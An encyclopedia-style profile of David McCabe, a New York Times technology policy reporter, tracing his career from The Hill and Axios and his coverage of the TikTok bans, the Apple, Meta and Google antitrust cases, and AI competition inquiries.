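# David McCabe: Technology Policy Reporter, from Axios to The New York Times

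## McCabe's path from The Hill and Axios to The New York Times

David McCabe is a reporter in the Washington bureau of The New York Times, where he covers technology policy, including the laws, investigations, lawsuits and lobbying that shape what technology companies may do. He worked at The Hill, a newspaper about Congress and federal politics, and then at Axios, an online news outlet, before joining the Times in 2019. As of December 2025, Prowly's *David McCabe*, an entry in a commercial database of journalists, still listed him in the same job and bureau.

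A technology policy reporter covers tech companies mostly through their dealings with government, such as hearings, votes at regulatory commissions, court complaints, and meetings between lobbyists and officials. Colleagues usually cover product launches and quarterly results. Journalists call a subject that one reporter covers continuously a beat. The printed credit for a story is its byline, and McCabe often shares one, called a co-byline, with Cecilia Kang and other Times colleagues. A scoop is a story that reports a fact before any other outlet does, and on this beat it often reveals what someone said in private.

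Much of the beat, including McCabe's later reporting on AI companies, involves US antitrust law, which prohibits mergers and agreements that harm competition. It also prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by anticompetitive means, though a company may lawfully become a monopoly by selling a better product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both enforce the law and divide investigations between them. McCabe's early stories also often cover the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.

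Most of what is known about McCabe's career before 2019 comes from the Times's announcement of his hiring. Business editor Ellen Pollock and technology editor Pui-Wing Tam sent it out on 5 August 2019, and Roush (2019) reprinted it in *NY Times hires McCabe to cover tech policy*. They mention a politics internship at The Huffington Post and internships in radio, followed by jobs covering technology policy and breaking news at The Hill and technology policy at Axios. He was to start at the Times in September. Pollock and Tam give no dates for the earlier jobs and name no story from The Hill, so the public record of that period is thin, though more is available about his time at Axios.

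### Reporting at Axios

Axios Login, the outlet's technology newsletter, summarised several of McCabe's stories in a few lines and credited him by name. One was a guide to the new members of the FTC, which Axios introduced as the agency with oversight of Google and Facebook. The guide covered what the commissioners' earlier careers suggested about their views. Joe Simons, the Republican chairman, had said he was open to taking on issues in the technology industry, and had served at the FTC in the early 2000s, when it sued to stop mergers in the markets for spirits and ice cream. Noah Phillips, another Republican, had handled much of the judiciary policy work for Senator John Cornyn, who during those years backed a patent bill that suited Silicon Valley companies worried about "patent trolls", firms that collect patents to sue over them. Axios called this only "some sign" that Phillips could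 be friendly to the industry, and it is weak evidence of his views, since a senator's aide works on the senator's bills.

In July 2018, Axios credited McCabe with reporting that FCC chairman Ajit Pai had enough votes to send Sinclair Broadcast Group's purchase of Tribune Media stations to an administrative law judge, who hears evidence within an agency much as a court would. Pai had spoken of "serious concerns" about the deal. About a week later, on 24 July, McCabe wrote about President Trump's attack on the FCC decision, which had put the purchase in peril. Axios (2018) lists another McCabe story the next day, about technology executives whom Congress expected back on Capitol Hill in the autumn.

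Another dispute at the FCC concerned why its website had broken down during debates over net neutrality, the principle that internet service providers should treat all traffic alike. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 under Tom Wheeler and repealed them under Pai. It takes public comments online before changing such rules, and its comment system ran into trouble in both 2014 and 2017. The cause mattered because a flood of comments from ordinary people would have been a rough sign of how many cared about the issue, while an attack would not. In 2018 the website Gizmodo published emails in which a former FCC technology official claimed that the 2014 trouble had been a cyberattack.

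Wheeler, who had been chairman at the time, denied it in Axios' *Ex-FCC chair says there was no net-neutrality cyberattack in 2014* (2018). The article ran on 7 June and is consistent with a story on the dispute that Axios credited to McCabe in the newsletter. An on-the-record denial from the person who had run the agency was new, but it could not settle the matter. Wheeler had a stake in the answer, because the comments of 2014 were part of the case for the rules he went on to pass. In remarks that McCabe also reported, Wheeler called it "painful" to see his legacy erased and warned that local internet monopolies would over time favour their own profits over consumers' choices.

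Whatever had slowed the site, the number of comments was also not a reliable guide to public opinion. A year earlier, Pressman (2017), in *FCC Buried By Fake and Hate-Filled Comments on Net Neutrality*, had described thousands of identical messages on the FCC's site, all in favour of rolling the rules back.

Pollock and Tam single out one scoop, on trade, crediting McCabe with the behind-the-scenes details of how the White House tried to calm technology companies' fears. The story that matches is Axios' *Scoop* (2018), published on 7 August. The Trump administration was then imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. Hardware companies depended on suppliers in China, while internet companies hoped to enter the Chinese market or return to it, and the industry's trade groups had already objected in public. Other outlets did not have the private meeting that White House officials held on Thursday 2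 August in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next door to the White House.

Staff from technology and telecom trade groups and representatives of some individual companies met with officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments, the US Trade Representative, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to two unnamed sources, the officials argued that tariffs would help the administration push China to change practices that hurt the industry, including the forced transfer of American intellectual property. Many of those who spoke wanted to know how the administration planned to get China to make those changes. The group also discussed the renegotiation of the North American Free Trade Agreement and changes to the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States.

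It is hard to tell from the story how well the reassurance worked. One source offered faint praise, telling Axios that the administration "did its best" to suggest a coherent strategy behind the "churn". Another said the industry was glad of the conversation and hoped for more meetings. The story reports no change in the tariffs. All the sources are anonymous, and no named official gives the White House's side. The account is therefore good evidence that the meeting took place and of what the two sides discussed, but weaker evidence of what the administration intended.

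### The move to the Times

Pollock and Tam described the job as covering "the activity in Washington around checking the power" of the largest technology companies. They wrote that lawmakers and regulators had turned their attention to the industry over antitrust, privacy, hate speech and misinformation, and that the companies were trying to influence the discussion. McCabe joined Cecilia Kang as the second Times reporter on the beat, which the editors called "increasingly newsy". Kang had been at the paper since 2015 and was previously senior technology correspondent at The Washington Post, according to *Cecilia Kang*, a professional biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In 2018 she and her Times colleagues won George Polk and Gerald Loeb awards for their coverage of Facebook.

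In the announcement, which Roush reprints, Pollock and Tam also write that McCabe, while at Axios, "early on spotted" the growing backlash against the technology companies, including conversations on the left about Amazon's reach. This is an employer's praise for a new colleague, and they cite no story or date for it. The Axios stories described above don't confirm it, because they begin in June 2018 and none of them is about Amazon.

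By then the argument over Amazon was well under way. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), an advocacy group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, had released a critical report called *Amazon's Stranglehold* in November 2016, before Axios launched in January 2017. By October 2017 Kang was reporting in the Times that Amazon had stepped up its lobbying in response to its critics, a story recorded in ILSR's *Amazon’s Charm Offensive Revealed by the New York Times, Quotes Stacy Mitchell* (2017). McCabe could have written about those critics in the months between Axios's launch and Kang's story, and a political reporter can be early in noticing that Washington has begun to listen to a complaint, even an old one. The editors' phrase "early on" may therefore be right, but only their word supports it.

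Two days after the announcement, McCabe was still reporting for Axios, by now on antitrust. On 7 August 2019, Axios (2019) published his report on the "right to repair", the demand that customers be free to have a device repaired by someone other than its manufacturer or the manufacturer's approved shops. The complaint was years old, but its advocates had now taken it to the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, which was examining the market power of the big technology platforms, and recast it as a competition issue.

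Nathan Proctor of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, summed up the reasoning as "Repair hurts sales." A customer who can get an old phone fixed cheaply puts off buying a new one, so in this view Apple gains by keeping repairs scarce. Apple answered that it wanted repairs done safely and correctly, and pointed to the Best Buy stores it had recently authorised for repairs. An incentive to restrict repair does not by itself violate antitrust law, and not all the advocates wanted to test the issue in court. Gay Gordon-Byrne of the Repair Association told the subcommittee that new legislation would serve its members best because lawsuits are slow and expensive.

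The House inquiry was one of several. The FTC had set up a technology task force, and the Justice Department had just announced a broad investigation. Axios pointed out that these inquiries gave the companies' competitors and critics a chance to steer investigators towards their own grievances.

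## Reporting on platform regulation, alone and with colleagues

Apart from covering AI, McCabe has mostly followed bills through legislatures, disputes over new laws through the courts, and antitrust cases from investigation to judgment at the Times. Many of these stories describe government efforts that were still in progress, several of which later failed.

### Bills in Montana and Washington

On 14 April 2023, the Montana House voted 54 to 43 to ban TikTok in the state. McCabe reported in The New York Times' *Montana Legislature Approves Outright Ban of TikTok* (2023) that TikTok would face fines for operating in Montana, as would Apple and Google if they let people download the app there. The ban would start in 2024, but would be lifted if ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sold the app to a company from a country the US does not consider an adversary.

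Supporters feared that Beijing could get Montanans' data through TikTok. They cited ByteDance's admission that some employees had improperly obtained journalists' data while looking into leaks. McCabe also reported doubts that the ban could work. A trade group funded by Apple and Google said the companies could not stop downloads in a single state, and critics said users could disguise their location. McCabe wrote that a court challenge was likely.

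Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 17 May, according to Freedom Forum's *Why Montana's TikTok Ban Is Unconstitutional*. He had wanted a broader law covering every social media app that gave users' personal information to a foreign adversary. Lawmakers had already narrowly voted down a similar idea and adjourned before considering the governor's version, according to the State of Montana's *Governor Gianforte Bans TikTok in Montana*. The expected court challenge followed, and a federal judge blocked the ban on 30 November 2023, a month before it was due to start.

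Congress then passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned nationally. McCabe was still covering the story in 2025. One headline that Prowly lists is about President Trump's claim to have found buyers, whom Trump described only as "a group of very wealthy people". Any sale also needed the Chinese government's approval.

In 2022 McCabe and Stephanie Lai wrote about the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill that stalled in Congress. It would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of competitors that depend on the same platform. Amazon, for instance, could not have placed its own-brand goods above other sellers' goods just because they were Amazon's.

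The bill had support in both parties, and its backers expected a vote before the August recess. By 21 July those hopes had "all but fizzled out", according to Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out* (2022). Fortune (2022) offered two reasons. Industry lobbyists were trying to delay the bill because Republicans, whose leaders opposed it, were likely to win the House. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had also told donors in July that the bill lacked the votes. The lobbying may well explain the lack of votes, but Schumer also decided whether the Senate would vote, and without a roll call outsiders could not check his count.

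The bill died when that Congress ended. Its supporters got two smaller antitrust measures in the year-end spending bill, which The Nation's *Big Tech's Monopoly on Congress* described in December 2022. One of the measures raised money for the FTC and the Justice Department through new fees on merger filings.

### The Supreme Court and social media

McCabe also covered the Supreme Court cases on laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to limit how social media platforms could remove posts or ban users. Supporters thought the platforms were silencing conservatives. Trade groups for the companies sued, arguing that platforms exercise free speech when they decide which posts to show, much as newspapers do when they choose which letters to print. The states replied that platforms are more like telephone companies, which have to carry everyone's calls.

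On 1 July 2024 the Court threw out both lower-court rulings and sent the cases back because neither appeals court had considered everything the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion largely accepted the newspaper comparison for feeds such as Facebook's, which made the Texas law much harder to defend.

### Apple, Meta and Google's advertising business

On 5 January 2024 McCabe and Tripp Mickle reported that the Justice Department might soon bring a broad antitrust case against Apple. They cited three unnamed sources, who said a suit could come as early as the first half of that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department could file broad antitrust lawsuit against Apple* (2024). The department had opened its investigation in 2019. Investigators had looked at, among other things, how the Apple Watch works better with the iPhone than with other phones. The idea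 is that someone who owns the watch will find it harder to switch to another phone.

9to5Mac's *US expected to hit Apple with major antitrust lawsuit this year* (2024) cited an earlier report that preparations for a case were "firing on all cylinders". Nylen's *Apple hit with massive antitrust case from DOJ, 16 states* (2024) reported that the Justice Department and 16 attorneys general sued on 21 March, eleven weeks after that forecast, and accused Apple of blocking rivals from hardware and software features on its devices. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused Apple's request to dismiss the case.

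The case against Meta went further and ended worse for the government. The FTC sued in December 2020, claiming that the company, then called Facebook, had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. A judge dismissed the suit in 2021, the agency rewrote it, and the trial began on 14 April 2025, with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg testifying on the first day. McCabe wrote a guide to the Trump administration's antitrust cases as the trial opened, and later an article on Meta's defence. According to Prowly, that article described how Meta called only a handful of witnesses to try to prove that it had helped the two apps after buying them.

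Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, mainly because the FTC had not met its burden of proving that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the ruling. He found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. This made it much less important whether Instagram would have done better on its own. Scott Wallsten noted in the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026) that the decision was one of two that autumn that disappointed supporters of tougher enforcement. The other let Google keep its search business whole.

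The case over Google's advertising business followed a similar path, except that the government initially won. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally maintained its advertising monopoly. McCabe reported the ruling, and Platformer's *Google may be on the brink of a breakup* quoted his story by name.

The case was about Google's publisher server, which websites use to manage the ad space they sell, and its ad exchange, which runs the auctions where advertisers bid for that space. Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied the two together. According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Google had also set dozens of policies that hurt competitors and tilted the auctions in its favour. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both products. McCabe covered an early hearing at which government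 lawyers signalled that they would press for a breakup.

Brinkema turned them down on 2 September 2026 in a two-page decision, reported in ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Her full opinion, released later that month, called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead change how it runs the business.

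The Justice Department had warned the judge that if Google kept the technology, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". Google had warned that its exchange handled 55 million requests a second and that a breakup would endanger a system many websites depend on. Montoya thinks the two Google rulings together change very little. Google's reaction is consistent with that view, since its vice president for regulatory affairs said the company was "very pleased" that the judge had rejected a breakup.

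In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2026) points out that the judges in both Google cases refused to order a breakup. One had looked possible in 2025, and a reader who followed only that year's headlines could easily have expected it, but McCabe had reported only a request.

### Shared bylines

Stories about regulating a technology company usually involve both Washington and the company, and few reporters have good sources in both places. On the Apple story, for example, McCabe covered the agencies that might sue, and Mickle covered Apple. A joint byline makes both reporters answerable for the article, but readers can't tell from it who found out what, so it would be wrong to credit McCabe alone with the forecast of the Apple suit.

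McCabe and Cecilia Kang share a beat. On 20 October 2020 they reported, with Daisuke Wakabayashi, that the Justice Department had sued Google over its search engine. *Google Antitrust Lawsuit* (2020), a collection of reactions to the lawsuit, reproduces the byline and a passage from the story. On a day like that, one Washington reporter can read the 57-page complaint while the other calls officials and lawmakers. Wakabayashi, who covered Google, brought knowledge of the company.

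McCabe has also worked with Adam Satariano and Kate Conger. Lawfare's *Adam Satariano* describes Satariano as a technology correspondent focused on digital policy, a subject close to McCabe's. But Satariano works from London, and European regulators often act on the same companies before American ones do. Conger is more like Mickle. Penguin Random House's *Kate Conger* says she lives in the San Francisco Bay Area and writes about Elon Musk and X, formerly Twitter. A story about a federal agency and X would need both McCabe's knowledge and Conger's.

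The joint stories described here include only one each with Kang, Mickle and Lai, too few to show that McCabe worked often with any of them. He and Kang may well have written many more together, but their shared beat doesn't establish that they did.

### News report, analysis or opinion

Newspapers publish several kinds of article about the same event, and readers can easily confuse them online, where a link often hides the label. In a news report, the reporter describes what happened and attributes disputed claims to the people who make them. In an analysis, the reporter explains why something happened or what it might lead to, and relies more openly on their own judgement. In an opinion article, the writer argues for what should happen. The Times has a separate department that publishes opinion.

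McCabe's news report on the Montana vote gives the result and the terms of the bill. He attributes the case for the ban to its supporters and the case against it to TikTok, the American Civil Liberties Union and others, and does not say whether Montana should ban the app. He also reports that the state's attorney general, whose office drafted the bill, was ready for a court fight.

A few sentences go beyond what anyone had said or done that day. McCabe called Montana's legislature an "unlikely battleground", wrote that the state would be in "uncharted territory" if it tried to ban the app, and predicted a lawsuit. These are judgements about what is unusual or likely, and a supporter of the ban could accept all of them. The Freedom Forum article, by contrast, argues in its title that the ban is unconstitutional. McCabe reported that free speech groups held that view, but that is not evidence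 that he agreed.

### Unnamed sources

Antitrust investigations are mostly confidential until the government sues. Agencies rarely discuss open cases, and officials who do so without permission may lose their jobs. Companies are often guarded too, because news of an investigation can move their share price. The government began investigating Apple in 2019 but didn't sue until 2024, and a reporter who quoted only named officials would have had little to publish about the investigation in those five years.

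People who talk in secret usually have a reason to. An official might want to push a company to settle, and a company's lawyer might want to get bad news out early. SiliconANGLE describes the Times's three sources on Apple only as "familiar with the matter". They could be government lawyers, Apple's lawyers or people at a rival company whom investigators had interviewed.

Readers can still check how many sources a story has, how closely it describes them, and whether the company responded. They can also look for the same news elsewhere, though two outlets may have talked to the same person. The best check is usually a later public document. In Apple's case, the lawsuit confirmed both the timing and the main complaint, that Apple's devices shut out rivals. The forecast was cautious, though. The sources said only that officials might sue in the first half of the year, so the story would not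 have been false if the Justice Department had waited until autumn.

Much of McCabe's other reporting on platform regulation requires less trust from readers. Montana's lawmakers voted in public, and Meta and the FTC argued their case in open court, so readers can check his accounts of both against the official record.

### Podcast appearances

McCabe has discussed this kind of work on a podcast featured on the University of North Carolina's technology policy site. He and the host, identified only as Matt in the undated summary, talked about relations between the press and big technology companies, the craft of reporting, and life as a journalist in Washington. The summary includes praise for McCabe's "intense dedication" to the craft and the question of how a reporter can cover technology policy "deeply and fairly" amid toxic politics and hot takes, but not his answer.

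McCabe was also a guest on The New York Times podcast *The Daily*, where he discussed Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, and the agency's attempt in a San Francisco court to block one of the biggest deals in Silicon Valley's history. The deal was probably Microsoft's purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard, which the FTC tried to block there in June 2023, though the episode's description does not name it. The judge refused to block that purchase the following month. The description also mentions a growing campaign to "finally rein in big tech". The word "finally" implies that the campaign was overdue, but the phrase is not a quotation from McCabe.

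## How McCabe reported AI as an antitrust question

An AI company needs chips and data centres to build its models, and a way to reach customers. When chatbots became popular in late 2022, a few large companies already controlled much of this. Nvidia was the biggest maker of AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google led cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power, and Google also had the most popular search engine. McCabe's AI stories from 2024 and 2025 are mainly about whether companies like these can use their position to dominate AI too.

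A cloud company could invest in an AI start-up on terms that tie the start-up to its own data centres, or a search company could pay phone makers to install only its chatbot. Neither is automatically illegal, since investors normally want something for their money and companies often pay for good placement. Legal trouble starts when a dominant company's deals shut competitors out of the market.

Whether an AI system is safe is a separate question from whether its maker faces competition, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is just as dangerous if it has ten competitors. The two can be confused in news about the FTC, which enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law. McCabe noted in *U.S. Clears Way for Antitrust Inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024) that in July 2023 the agency began investigating whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had harmed consumers through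 its collection of data. The case for that investigation did not depend on OpenAI's size.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships

In January 2024, the FTC turned to market power and opened an inquiry into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic, another AI start-up. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. It also supplied the computing power that OpenAI used to train its models, according to the Associated Press' *US antitrust enforcers will investigate leading AI companies Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI*.

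When a cloud company invests in an AI start-up, the deal can suit both sides. The start-up gets computing it couldn't otherwise afford, and much of the investor's money comes back as payment for cloud services. But the investor may also gain influence over a company that could have become a competitor, or see its technology before anyone else. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the agency would look at deals that let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access".

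The FTC was using its power to demand information from companies for a study, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The study ended with a staff report in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for start-ups to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They did not accuse any company of an antitrust violation.

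In a related investigation of a possible violation, the FTC was looking into whether Microsoft had structured its deal with the start-up Inflection AI to avoid a merger review, according to Axios' *U.S. to open broad antitrust probe into AI giants*, which credited The Wall Street Journal with reporting it first. Companies must notify the government before completing a large acquisition. Microsoft had hired many of Inflection's people without buying the company, and the FTC wanted to know whether this was effectively an acquisition. Microsoft said the agreements had given it "the opportunity to recruit individuals" and that it was confident it had met its reporting obligations.

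### The scoop of June 2024

On 5 June 2024 McCabe reported that the Justice Department and the FTC had agreed on which of them would investigate the leading AI companies. The Justice Department would take the lead on Nvidia, and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies had reached the agreement over the previous week and expected to complete it within days.

The two agencies' powers overlap, so without such deals a company might have to answer two sets of investigators about the same conduct, and the government might take different positions on it. Before either agency opens an investigation, it clears the matter with the other, and the case usually goes to whichever knows the industry better. When both want to investigate the same company, senior officials have to bargain. McCabe reported that senior officials at both agencies had taken part in this negotiation.

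An agreement like this only gives an agency permission to investigate. It is news mainly because the agencies divided responsibility for investigating Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in a similar way in 2019 and, as McCabe pointed out, the government went on to sue all four. That is a reason to take the 2024 agreement seriously, though the suits came one to five years later. The day after McCabe's story, Axios described the government's record in those cases as "spotty", and the government has since lost its case against Meta.

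McCabe relied on two people who knew about the matter but lacked permission to discuss it. He identified one as an FTC official, which is more than readers learned about the sources for the Apple forecast. At least one source therefore worked for a party to the negotiation and could know its terms first-hand, but that source's employer also had an interest in looking active on AI. Nvidia and spokeswomen for both agencies declined to comment, and Microsoft and OpenAI did not immediately respond. The New York Times' *US clears way for antitrust inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024), a shortened version that ran in other newspapers, left out the detail about the official.

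The Associated Press and Axios soon reported the same division of cases, and both credited the Times with breaking the story. The Associated Press confirmed the arrangement with two unnamed sources and Axios with one, though these sources may overlap with McCabe's. None of the companies denied it. The Associated Press went slightly further than McCabe, writing that the agencies had "decided to investigate", while he wrote only that the deal allowed them to proceed.

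McCabe's caution looks right in hindsight, because little has come of the agreement in public. By late 2026, no antitrust suit over AI against Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI had surfaced, nor had any announcement that the investigations were over. According to *Eyes on AI*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of the FTC investigations begun under President Biden, with the aim of stopping any that would unduly burden AI innovation. This put the FTC's work on Microsoft and OpenAI in doubt, but the instruction did not cover the Justice Department's work on Nvidia.

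The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 as part of a consumer protection investigation. A reader who remembered McCabe's scoop could easily mistake the subpoenas for a follow-up to it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the agency wanted documents about recent security incidents.

### Google's payments for search defaults

The Justice Department's 2020 suit over Google's search engine was the court test of the link between an old monopoly and AI. It centered on search defaults, the search engines that browsers and phones use unless the user changes them, which most people never do. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to be the default, a total of $26.3 billion in 2021.

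The government argued that paying to be the default brought Google more searches, which it used to learn which results people found useful. Better results attracted more users and more advertising, and the advertising revenue paid for the next round of contracts. A competitor with a good search engine but few users could not collect the same data or easily offer Apple enough money to switch. Google replied that people chose its search engine because it was the best.

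Judge Amit Mehta accepted that Google's product was very good, but ruled on 5 August 2024 that the contracts had broken the law. The Benton Institute's *‘Google Is a Monopolist,’ Judge Rules in Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes his conclusion: "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly." He then had to choose a remedy, a court order to restore competition.

### How AI took over the remedies hearing

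The hearing on remedies began in April 2025 and lasted three weeks. The government's 2020 complaint had barely mentioned AI, as Michigan Public (2025) noted, but by the second week AI had become the hearing's main subject. McCabe wrote about this change in *How Google's Antitrust Case Could Upend the A.I. Race*, published in the Times on 1 May 2025. The first witness, the computer scientist Gregory Durrett, gave the judge a short introduction to AI. AI came up more than two dozen times during 90 minutes of testimony by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

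McCabe wrote that a lawsuit about the past had "effectively turned into a fight about the future". This is his interpretation, but those details support it. Both sides had good reason to talk about AI, because a remedy has to work in the future market. If people were about to start asking chatbots what they used to ask Google, an order that covered only search engines might open up a market that no longer mattered much.

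The government said Google would carry its search monopoly into AI. It argued that Google could use the data behind its search engine to improve Gemini, its chatbot, and then use Gemini to protect the search engine. Government lawyers produced documents showing that in 2024 Google had considered deals with phone makers and wireless carriers to give Gemini prime placement next to its search engine. The proposed deals looked much like the contracts that Mehta later ruled illegal. Google dropped the plan after his ruling, though it reached a separate agreement with Samsung.

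Two of Google's competitors described obstacles they faced. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity, an AI search start-up, testified that one phone company liked Perplexity's assistant but could not make it the default because of its obligations to Google. Nicholas Turley, who ran ChatGPT for OpenAI, said OpenAI had asked for access to Google's search data and been refused. He said that with the data, OpenAI could "build a better product faster". He added that OpenAI would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser if the court forced a sale.

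Google argued that chatbots proved competition was working. ChatGPT had more users than any other chatbot, including Gemini, and had gained them without Google's data or a court order. John Schmidtlein, Google's lead lawyer, told the judge that ChatGPT was "doing just fine". A Google executive testified that the agreement with Samsung left the phone maker free to work with other AI companies.

Google's best evidence was ChatGPT's popularity, which showed that a company could reach hundreds of millions of people without being the default on their phones. It is weaker evidence that other AI companies could do the same. OpenAI had a famous product and billions of dollars from Microsoft, while Perplexity was small enough for one lost phone contract to matter. Even OpenAI still needed other companies' search technology. Kahn (2025) reported in *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one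 big reason* that, according to Turley's testimony, OpenAI hoped to answer about 80 per cent of ChatGPT's searches from its own index and was "nowhere near close".

The government's witnesses, Turley and Shevelenko, had an interest in the result because they were asking for help against a competitor. Google's decision to drop the Gemini plan may show that the company didn't need exclusive deals for AI, or only that it was behaving well while a judge was watching.

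### The remedies and the appeals

Mehta asked lawyers at the closing arguments how much future competition should affect his decision, according to one of the McCabe stories that Prowly lists. Future competition ended up affecting the decision a great deal. On 2 September 2025 he refused to make Google sell Chrome and let the company keep paying for placement, but he barred exclusive contracts for both search and Gemini. In December he also limited default contracts to one year, so that competitors would get regular chances to bid.

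Google must also share some of its data with qualified competitors. The most valuable part is its search index, the organised list of web pages that a search engine consults to answer a query. Chatbots also need an index to answer questions about today's news or a local shop. Kahn explains that many AI companies had been paying to use the index behind Microsoft's Bing, which handles only about 4 per cent of searches and is less reliable on unusual ones. Mehta's order would give them a single snapshot of Google's index and some data on how people use the results. Mehta refused them continuous access because he wanted them to build their own indexes and not become "free riders".

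His main reason for restraint was AI itself. Mehta thought the new AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been in decades, and saw less need to break up Google when the market was already changing. He also found that Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal conduct, and worried that a ban on payments would hurt companies such as Mozilla that depended on them. He was frank about having to predict the future, which he called "not exactly a judge's forte", in a passage quoted in WBHM's *What does the Google antitrust ruling mean for the future of AI?*

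Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thought his prediction was wrong. She argued that Mehta had treated generative AI as "a magic solution for search competition" without examining how much of Google's strength in AI came from search. She pointed to the search queries that Google can use to train its models, the many products where it can promote them, and the money it has to invest. The order answers part of her complaint by limiting exclusive deals for Gemini. But it leaves Google with most of that money, and data sharing doesn't stop Google from putting Gemini into products that people already use.

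Others complained that Mehta had gone too far. In May 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, urged the appeals court to reverse the order. It argued in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that the order reached AI markets on which the court had never ruled. Mehta never found that Google had a monopoly in chatbots. But a court may try to stop a company from repeating its illegal conduct with a new product, and the dispute is about how close Gemini is to search.

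Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and wants the whole judgment thrown out, including the finding that it broke the law, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The Justice Department and the states followed on 3 February, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. They want the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies. The court had not yet set a date for oral argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* on 21 October 2026.

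### McCabe on The Daily, and the Times's own lawsuit

Two days after the September ruling, McCabe discussed it on *The Daily*. He covered the history of the case and the terms of the order, which are matters of record, and also gave his judgement that the ruling was a win for Google. Many others shared that view. Kahn wrote that Google had escaped "largely unscathed", and the Bloomberg Law headline about the appeal called the result a "home run".

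McCabe's judgement is easy to defend if the ruling is compared with what the government had asked for. Compared with Google's position before the lawsuit, the ruling was a loss, since the company gave up its exclusive contracts and has to hand data to competitors. McCabe was describing who came out ahead, without saying who deserved to.

The programme also disclosed that the Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. McCabe's May 2025 article included a similar notice, with the explanation that the Times alleges copyright infringement of news content and that both companies deny wrongdoing. The disclosure was relevant because McCabe's employer was suing OpenAI, which stood to gain from strong remedies against Google and had among the most at stake in the ruling. This doesn't show bias in his reporting, and it isn't obvious which way a bias would run. News organisations can also have business ties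 to AI companies. The Associated Press ended its story on the 2024 investigations by disclosing that it licenses part of its archive to OpenAI.

McCabe's AI reporting is harder to trace after 2025. In May 2026 the Times published *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released* (Mickle, Barnes and Frenkel, 2026), which reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new AI models. Four reporters wrote the story, but a blog that reposted its opening names only three and has a gap where the fourth name should be. The missing reporter could be McCabe or any of several colleagues, so the story can't be counted as his. It would also have been a change of subject for him, because the officials were discussing whether new models met safety standards, not market power.
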